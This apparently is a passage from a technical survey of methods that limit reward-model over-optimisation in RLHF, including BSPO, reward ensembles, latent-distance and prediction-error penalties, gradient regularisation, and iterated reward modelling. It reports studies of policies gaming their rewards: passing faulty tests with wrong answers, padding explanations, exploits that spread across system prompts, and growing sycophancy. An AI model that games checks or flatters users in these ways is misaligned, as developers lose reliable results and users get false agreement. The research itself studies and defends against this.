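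With Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO's win rate reached 55.8% partway through training before falling to 21.0%, while BSPO finished at 40.4%. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would therefore have given a better policy than BSPO's final one, provided that someone could identify the peak. DPO also finished ahead of BSPO in this setting, at 49.2%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported the opposite ranking.

The choice of judge affected the size of BSPO's gains but not the ranking of the methods. When Gemma-3-27B-it, a model unrelated to the others in the experiment, judged the Pythia 1B summaries, BSPO's win rate dropped from 40.4% to 21.9% and Dr.GRPO's from 21.0% to 13.3%.

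BSPO also took longer to run than Dr.GRPO. On eight GPUs, one training step took 9.9 seconds against 7.5 with Pythia 1B, and 13.4 against 10.7 with Qwen2.5 1.5B. This is consistent with Dai and colleagues' claim that BSPO adds almost no overhead to PPO, because Dr.GRPO, unlike PPO, has no value network to train.

### Larger models and unfamiliar prompts

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of BSPO on a policy with more than 7 billion parameters, and no developer appears to have reported using it in a released model. WorkDL, a website that collects benchmark results, lists one further score for BSPO, a peak gold reward of 1.21 on conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset. The score is hard to interpret without the details of that experiment.

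Slow adoption is common for methods of this kind. Lambert observes that many regularisation techniques appear in one study and disappear from the next generation of models, while the KL penalty remains the most popular. Larger reward models may also need less protection. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an account of how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, reports that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses better. The largest proxy in BSPO's main experiment had 2.7 billion parameters, and the smallest was based on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

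The same account also covers unfamiliar prompts, a problem Dai and colleagues leave to future work. NVIDIA's researchers found that such prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore trained only on prompts from the reward model's own dataset and left out mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checks were more reliable. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME25, a mathematics benchmark, by 2%. Restricting prompts this way would complement BSPO, which restricts only responses.

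## Other ways to recognise unfamiliar responses

BSPO uses next-token probabilities to recognise unfamiliar text, so it can miss a response that is unusual only as a whole. Other methods assess the whole response and flag it when reward models give it very different scores, when a reward model's internal representation of it is unusual, or when a network trained on typical responses fails to predict its features. Gradient regularisation instead steers training away from regions where the reward changes too sharply.

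### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree on responses like those in the data. They extrapolate differently on other responses, so a wide spread in their scores can indicate that a response is unfamiliar.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on reward data, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Their accuracy on held-out data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty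 was weak.

Coste and colleagues proposed three rules in 2023 for combining the scores r₁, …, r_K that an ensemble gives to one response:

mean: r̄

worst case: min(r₁, …, r_K)

variance-weighted: r̄ − c s²

Here r̄ is the average score, s² is the variance of the scores, and c sets the cost of disagreement.

Reward models' scores must be comparable before the lowest is chosen, but each model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. The lowest score might therefore come from the model with the lowest zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred near zero.

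In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one expression. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a gloomier distribution Q at a cost. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + λ KL(Q ‖ p) }

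This is the KL-regularised objective with the sign of the reward reversed. Its solution is proportional to p exp(−r/λ), and substituting that back gives

effective reward = −λ log E_p[exp(−r/λ)]

The result approaches the mean score as λ grows, because the adversary must stay close to p, and the lowest score as λ approaches zero. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expression equals μ − σ²/(2λ), which is the variance-weighted rule with c = 1/(2λ). For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same λ here as in the policy's KL penalty, so a lighter KL penalty also makes the reward estimate more pessimistic.

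Suppose four reward models give a response a score of 3 and a fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the worst case is −1.

| λ | Exact expression | Variance-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −4.20 |

At λ = 0.25, the variance-weighted rule gives a value far below the lowest of the five members' scores, so it can't be the mean of any distribution over those scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default for small ensembles, although a variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 71%.

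The minus sign in front of the variance is a choice. In a second derivation, Hahami and colleagues use Bayes' rule to average over the uncertainty, which turns the minus into a plus, so uncertain responses gain reward. Pessimism therefore needs a separate justification, such as the winner's curse. The paper explains what each rule assumes, but it has no experiments to show which one trains the best policy.

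Ensembles also take a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, covers base models of up to 32 billion parameters but stops at 4 billion for one type of ensemble because of the compute required.

### Errors that every reward model shares

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of five reward models reduced reward hacking compared with single models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Policies still wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for summary quality, and chatbots overused stock answer formats. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user.

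Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. Suppose J reward models have errors of variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between members. The error of their mean score then has the same variance as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, is

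σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

if the members share the same average error on the prompt. For five models with σ² = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Correlation, ρ | Independent models they are worth | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last two columns always add up to σ², so if individual errors stay the same size, the mean is less reliable when the members disagree less. Disagreement can still be a useful warning when individual errors are larger on unfamiliar responses, as long as the members don't all make the same errors.

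An ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its models share. If a response's true quality were two points lower and every model overrated it by two points more, the scores would be the same. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality, but Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in that measure can't be distinguished from a shared error. They propose using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

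### Distance inside the reward model

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. It treats responses with similar numbers as similar, so the distance between these lists might show which responses are unfamiliar to it. In an ordinary reward model, the numbers also contain much information that has nothing to do with quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, October 2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model designed to remove this irrelevant information.

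InfoRM compresses each response into a vector s of 128 or 256 numbers, adds random noise, and calculates the reward from s alone. For a pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log σ(r(s₁) − r(s₂)) + β [KL(p(s₁|y₁) ‖ N) + KL(p(s₂|y₂) ‖ N)]

where p(s|y) is the distribution of the noisy vector for a response, N is a standard normal distribution, and β sets the strength of compression. If s held no information about the response, p(s|y) could equal N every time and the second term would be zero. Every detail that s retains adds to the loss, so training keeps a detail only if it helps enough to predict people's choices. This is an information bottleneck. On RewardBench, a test of reward models on data unlike their training data, InfoRM was between 1.2 and 3.8 points more accurate than a standard reward model. On held-out data from the training collections, the two were mostly about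 equal.

To find outliers, Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where μ is the mean vector and Σ the covariance matrix for responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With more dimensions, it gives more weight to directions in which ordinary responses vary little. If their standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of one unit counts as 0.5 in the first and 10 in the second.

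The researchers had GPT-4 flag repetitive, overly cautious or off-topic responses from trained policies. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the flagged responses lay much further from the mean than the others. Straight-line distance and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, did not separate the two groups.

The policy then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ D(s)

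Unlike a KL penalty, this one costs nothing when a policy merely changes its wording, as long as s stays the same.

Miao and colleagues compared the two penalties using InfoRM as the reward model for both. GPT-4 judged the responses. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Helpfulness: latent penalty wins | Helpfulness: KL wins | Harmlessness: latent penalty wins | Harmlessness: KL wins |
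|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2% | 17.0% | 31.6% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4% | 16.8% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

The researchers chose the KL weight from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the large gap on helpfulness. The gap was much smaller on harmlessness, where reward hacking was more common. The latent penalty may therefore help mainly by leaving the policy freer to improve, rather than by protecting it better. The bottleneck alone was not always enough. With Qwen2.5, InfoRM without a penalty won 29.7% of harmlessness comparisons against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, and lost 37.8%.

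Outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so developers can't simply add this penalty to an existing reward model. When the compression was too weak (β below 0.1), signs of hacking returned late in training.

Another weakness is that μ and Σ describe the starting policy's responses instead of the reward model's training data. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned their starting policies on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, but trained their reward models on comparisons collected by Anthropic. Like the usual KL penalty, the latent penalty can therefore discourage responses that the reward model's training data covers well. The evidence also concerns conspicuous failures, such as repetitive or off-topic responses. Under the criteria used, GPT-4 would not have flagged an answer that was fluent and confident but false.

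### Prediction error

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used prediction error to encourage exploration. They train one network to predict another's output in situations the policy has already visited, then reward the policy for finding situations where the prediction fails. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) reverses the idea with a method called caution, which penalises responses where the prediction is poor.

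Let T(x, y) be the output of one of the reward model's internal layers, and P(x, y) a smaller network's prediction of it. The score for choosing between responses is

r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The predictor trains only on typical responses and needs no human labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to mathematics questions from GSM8K's training data. They sampled N answers to each test question, with N up to 512, and picked the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512, on GSM8K and on two harder problem sets.

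| Problems | Score used | Best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward and penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward and penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
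| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline at large N, and the combined score did best. On the harder problems, results were better without the reward model. The predictor had not been trained on such problems either, but it favoured ordinary-looking answers, while the reward model favoured bad ones.

Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also didn't give its final number in the required format, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. So the penalty may have detected a formatting mistake that tends to accompany wrong answers, not an error in the reasoning.

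The method can also work less well if the predictor is too good. Larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error but gave 78.4% to 80.2% accuracy at N = 512, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller ones. They had learned to predict the reward model's features even for unusual responses, so their prediction error no longer flagged those responses. When the predictor learned the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, as in the original exploration method, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

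These results cover only selection from a fixed policy's samples. Choosing the best of 512 responses gives a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats from that policy, and reinforcement learning often goes much further. A policy trained on the combined score could learn to write bad responses that the predictor handles well.

### Flat regions of the reward

Ackermann and colleagues assume that similar responses should have similar true rewards. If adding a few brackets to an answer greatly raises its proxy reward, the proxy is probably wrong about at least one of the two versions. Their method steers training away from such sharp peaks in the proxy reward without measuring distance from any reference policy.

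Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most t, but their proxy rewards differ by g, which is larger. Averaged over pairs of the policy's responses, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 (σ(g) − σ(t))² × P

where P is the probability of drawing such a pair. With t = 0.5 and g = 3, the reward model predicts that people would choose one response 95% of the time, when the true figure is at most 62%. A policy that rarely produces such pairs avoids this source of error.

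To find flatter regions, gradient regularisation penalises the gradient, which shows how fast the average proxy reward J changes as training adjusts the policy's parameters. The policy maximises

J − λ ‖∇J‖²

The slopes around a narrow peak are steep, so the penalty favours broad peaks. Calculating the penalty's effect exactly would take a lot of computation, so the researchers instead compute the gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it, and compute the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the gradients shows which way to adjust the parameters to reduce the slope. In one set-up this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

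### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly, using an existing technique called reference resets. Training starts with an ordinary KL penalty of weight λ, and the current policy periodically replaces the reference policy. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. The optimum of the first round is proportional to π_ref exp(r/λ). The second round starts from that policy and multiplies it by exp(r/λ) again, so after i rounds the optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(i r/λ), the same as with an ordinary penalty of weight λ/i.

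In practice, resets did better than any fixed weight the researchers tried with a 1-billion-parameter policy. These are the win rates against reference summaries of Reddit posts, according to a gold reward model:

| Policy | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

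After each reset the gradient grew sharply, then shrank once the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell with it. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. The measurements fit this explanation, but they show only that the gradient and the loss fell together.

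### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

The direct test used gradient regularisation without a KL penalty. The researchers trained policies to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm and searched for the best strength of each method. The table shows win rates against reference answers.

| Policy size (parameters) | KL penalty | Reference resets with KL | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
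| 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation led at all three sizes, but by only 1.6 points over KL at the two smaller ones. The researchers repeated the whole process twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with new starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularisation helped most clearly when the reward model was weak. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the most accurate reward model.

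The evidence is stronger for mathematics problems graded by a language-model judge. Over three seeds, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0% true accuracy with gradient regularisation and 24.2% with a KL penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 67.8%, compared with 55.5% under the KL penalty.

Despite these results, the theory doesn't closely match practice. It assumes that the policy samples actions from a normal distribution over a continuous space, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of similarity under which the true reward changes gradually. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

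They also warn that a reward model can be wrong over a broad, flat region. Gradient regularisation could then lead the policy there, and the small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this happen, but it is easy to imagine a reward model that overrates all confident answers by about the same amount. Small changes to such an answer would barely affect its score, so there would be no sharp peak for the regularisation to avoid.

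### When distance and disagreement conflict

Distance and disagreement do not always identify the same responses as unfamiliar. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026) reported that more conservative training moved a policy's responses closer to the reward model's training data but increased disagreement about the responses' rewards.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO on UltraFeedback, using three penalty weights. They then trained each resulting policy with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. Distance is the cosine distance between a reward model's internal representation of a response and its average representation of UltraFeedback responses. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the three scores. The last column adds up, over the whole run, the amounts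 by which growth in the proxy reward exceeded growth in true accuracy.

| DPO penalty weight | Distance from reward data | Disagreement | Reward-hacking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | between the other two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that conservative offline training can make later reward hacking worse, but the evidence is weak. Their three values would rise steadily one time in six if the order were random, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The penalty weight in the reinforcement learning stage also increased with the DPO weight, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. For most of training, the proxy reward had grown less than true accuracy, which is the opposite of over-optimisation, but the measure ignores those periods.

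The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a heavier penalty makes the policy's output less varied, but the variety they measured was almost the same for all three policies. The proof they give for this claim in their appendix instead shows that a heavier penalty should make the output more varied.

The conflict between distance and disagreement is still plausible, because closeness to an average is weak evidence of coverage. If half of a dataset is poems and half is computer code, the average lies between the two, where there may be no data. UltraFeedback covers many subjects, so a response can move towards its average without becoming more like any response in it. Cosine distance also does not account for how much the data vary in each direction, and it was one of the measures that failed to identify hacked responses in Miao and colleagues' tests.

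The result is therefore a reason to distrust this particular distance measure, but it does not show that closeness to the reward data is useless. It also does not show that disagreement is a better guide, since the models in an ensemble can all make the same mistake. Researchers would need to compare both signals with the reward model's actual errors on the same responses to learn which one tracks reliability. Dai and colleagues did this for token support, but Sahoo and colleagues did not do it for distance or disagreement.

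## Errors on familiar responses, faulty tests and retraining the reward model

Keeping a policy near familiar responses does not help when the reward model misjudges those responses. If the people who compared responses favoured longer, more flattering or more confident answers, exploits based on those traits are in-distribution. A support constraint then allows them, and the reward models in an ensemble are all likely to score them too highly.

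### Biases in the comparisons

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines the training data of widely used reward models for the source of five biases: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Even a small bias matters, because optimisation enlarges it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF turns a slight preference for length in the comparison data into a much larger one in the policy.

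Correcting one bias in a reward model can shift optimisation pressure to another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, sycophancy and expressed confidence are the features most likely to replace length when a developer stops rewarding it. In one study the paper cites, two methods of weakening the link between length and reward lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

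### Sycophancy as a measured case

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measured how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief. The researchers took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models then scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

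The researchers then used best-of-n sampling to test whether this gap predicted the effect of optimisation. A larger n made the selected answer agree with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The prediction held even though they had measured the gap on a different model's answers. The 30 to 40% figure applies to prompts with deliberately inserted mistakes, not to ordinary conversations.

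The KL penalty limits this effect but does not reverse it. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for any other. At the KL-regularised optimum, the probability of agreement changes by

Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z(x)

where Cov is again the covariance under the reference policy. For large λ this is approximately Cov(g, r)/λ. If agreeing answers score higher on average, a heavier penalty shrinks the increase in sycophancy towards zero, but sycophancy still increases. The direction is the same under a chi-squared penalty, as long as no response has reached zero.

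Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer half a point more than every correction.

| Method | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 32% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 41% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.25 | 76% |
| Support constraint alone | 100% |

Average scores can mislead when optimisation is strong. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Corrections score higher on average, and with a KL penalty weight of λ = 10 the probability of agreement falls from 30% to 28%. With λ = 1, the few agreeing answers that score 10 raise it to 97%. A heavy KL penalty protects the policy here because the problem comes from a few extreme scores rather than a general preference for agreement.

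Shapira and colleagues also trace the bias to the people who compare responses. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward favours agreement when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correction are positive on average. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth loses to it 99% of the time, the average log-odds are slightly negative and the reward favours correction. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake.

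Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the half-point example, a penalty of half a point would keep agreement at 30%. Training would need a reliable detector of such agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They derived the smallest sufficient penalty but did not train a policy with it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human comparisons therefore do not always favour flattery, and penalising all agreement would also penalise many good answers.

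### When a test gives the reward

When a program checks mathematical answers or runs code against tests, the reward has no training set of responses, so there is no b(a|s) to estimate and there are no familiar responses for the policy to stay near. A test can still accept wrong answers, and a penalty can then only limit how far the policy moves from its starting model.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what this limit achieves when the reward is 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing. Suppose training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of the pass rate minus λ times the KL divergence. This quantity never falls, so the KL divergence is at most the gain in pass rate divided by λ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the change in the rate of exploitation:

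|h − h_ref| ≤ √(KL / 2)

Here h is the probability that the policy passes with a wrong answer, and h_ref is the same probability for the reference policy. The bound limits how far h can differ from h_ref in either direction. It guarantees that exploitation stays rare only if h_ref and the KL divergence are both small. If h_ref is 1% and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the exploitation rate is at most 11%. At 2 nats, the bound allows any rate up to 100%.

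Setting λ high enough to guarantee such a small divergence would prevent almost all learning. If the starting model passes 40% of the time, guaranteeing at most 0.02 nats requires λ = 30, and the optimal policy's odds of passing would then be only about 3% higher than the starting model's.

According to the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, exploits make up a small share of passing answers on easy problems. Passing answers all earn the same reward, so for each prompt the ratio of exploits to correct answers stays as it was in the reference policy. If the reference policy answers correctly 40% of the time and exploits the test 1% of the time, exploits make up 2.4% of passing answers at any λ. On a hard problem where it answers correctly 0.1% of the time and exploits the test 1% of the time, they make up 91%.

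Actual training may not preserve this ratio. Moya and colleagues show that exploits contribute more to the reward gradient as they become a larger share of passing answers. An update that favours correct answers over failing ones may favour exploits even more. In their simplest example, without a penalty, whichever of the exploit and the correct answer is more common at the start takes share from the other.

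They also prove that no method using only the test's results can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. Suppose answers A and B both pass, but only one is correct. Training is the same whichever one it is, so an update that makes A rarer reduces exploits in one case and correct answers in the other. A KL penalty cannot avoid this problem because it depends only on the policy and its reference, but extra information about which answers are correct can.

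Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a digit-replacement task whose test checked only part of the answer. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also checked passing answers fully and used the results to correct each update, 97.2% were correct. Checking only a quarter of the passing answers still gave 95.2%. They had deliberately taught the starting model to exploit the test, so the experiment shows how strongly training can amplify an exploit, not how often one appears by itself. In a smaller simulation from the same work, gradient regularisation failed to stop exploitation.

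### Which test errors do harm

Some faulty tests do much more damage than others. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained language models with about 4 billion parameters to explain decisions made by access-control rules. A program could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. They trained against this exact checker and faulty versions of it for 150 steps. The starting model had a true score of 0.731.

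| What the checker rewarded | Checker's score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the relevant facts | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Facts sufficient for the decision, with no penalty for extras | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| As many relevant facts as possible, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| The right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third checkers led the models to pad their explanations with irrelevant facts. The checker that looked only at the decision gave nearly every response full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. A checker that confused closely related facts did no clear harm, with true scores of 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs.

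Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 21% for the checker of sufficient facts and 50% for the one that looked only at decisions. In ten further runs, training on the checker of sufficient facts always gave a lower true score than training on the exact checker, though the gap varied. A developer with enough answers of known quality could measure any test's error rate in a similar way.

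### A KL penalty under a different system prompt

Penalising change from the starting model can work well if that model rarely exploits the test. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The training test had a known weakness, and they measured true accuracy with separate, reliable tests.

They compared an ordinary KL penalty with one that applies under a different system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The model trained on the problems under one system prompt, while the second penalty kept its responses under the default prompt close to the starting model's. These are the results under the training prompt:

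| Training method | Accuracy | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No regularisation | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% ± 7.8 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0.0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% ± 0.4 |

Without regularisation, exploitation spread to other prompts and reached 53.6% under one that explicitly forbade it. The ordinary penalty eliminated exploitation but kept accuracy within 3 points of the starting model under all four prompts tested. Computing the penalty under the default prompt instead raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points over the ordinary penalty, and exploitation never exceeded 0.2%.

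Giving each penalty a weight of 0.05 does not make them equally strong, because they apply to different responses. A lighter ordinary penalty might have kept more of the accuracy gain. The gap in accuracy is also about as large as the variation between runs, although the same method was more accurate under every prompt.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty under the default prompt makes the model less likely to try an exploit during training, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to reward one. When they instead taught exploitation through demonstrations, a similar penalty lowered the exploitation rate from 69.5% to 10.7% under other prompts, but the rate remained at 74.2% under the training prompt. The penalty can therefore keep a model from discovering an exploit, but it does not make the model unlearn one demonstrated in the training data.

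### Collecting new comparisons

When the reward is learned, a developer can also widen the range of responses on which the reward model is reliable. In iterated RLHF, people compare responses from the latest policy, the developer retrains the reward model on their choices, and policy training begins again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at those distances and was much closer to the proxy score. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

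Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Training it on only the latest batch was less effective but still much better than stopping after one round. Since that batch was no larger than the first, the improvement did not come only from more data. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest one, although combining them worked better with larger reward models.

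Iterated RLHF requires new labels in every round, and training on all the comparisons takes more compute each time. New comparisons also do not remove a bias shared by the people who make them, and an experiment with a gold model cannot test for this problem.

Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the safest choice, though it discards the previous round's policy training. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. When Wolf and colleagues always continued from the latest policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

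One reason may be that the first reward model's errors still count if the second round measures distance from the first round's policy. As with reference resets, the rewards from both rounds then add up in the KL-regularised optimum. In the three-response example with λ = 1, suppose the new reward model lowers the exploit's score from 10 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A policy that continues from the first round still gives the exploit 88% of the time, while one that restarts from π_ref gives it less than 0.1% of the time.

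### Reweighting old comparisons

Retraining does not always require new labels. In their 2025 work on off-policy corrected reward modelling, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a comparison between y₁ and y₂ is

π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x) / (π_ref(y₁|x) π_ref(y₂|x))

where π_ref is the model that wrote both responses. With enough data, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons between the current policy's own responses. The method also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate near it.

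The table gives win rates against reference responses, according to an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The reweighted runs had three training stages, with a new reward model for each one after the first.

| Task | Policy | Standard training | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% ± 2.7 | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
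| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Instructions | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for instructions, and most were measured in a single run. They may come more from the new reference policy than from the weights. In a separate test with Pythia 1B, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Switching to a new reference policy while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

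In practice, the weights were nearly equal. Exact weights vary so much that a few comparisons could dominate the training, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. If the current policy makes two responses each 22,000 times as likely as before, the exact weight of that comparison is about 484 million, but the flattened weight is only about 1.02. Retraining a reward model with equal weights as a control would show whether such small differences matter.

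Reweighting also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, which rules out many public datasets. It cannot add information about a kind of response that appears in none of the comparisons.

### Moving the reference policy with the data

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to BSPO, updates the reference policy in DPO and two similar methods. Whenever the policy generates new responses for labelling, a copy of it becomes the reference policy for training on those responses.

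Each run trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same total number of comparisons. Compared with ordinary DPO, splitting the labelling into two rounds and moving the reference raised the win rate against human-written text from 72.0% to 80.2% for summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% for helpful answers. Because both the data and the reference changed, these gains can't be attributed to the reference alone. A cleaner test varied only the reference, with new comparisons collected at every training step.

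| Task | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 77.2% ± 0.4 | 89.5% ± 1.4 |
| Helpful answers | 90.6% ± 0.9 | 93.5% ± 0.4 |
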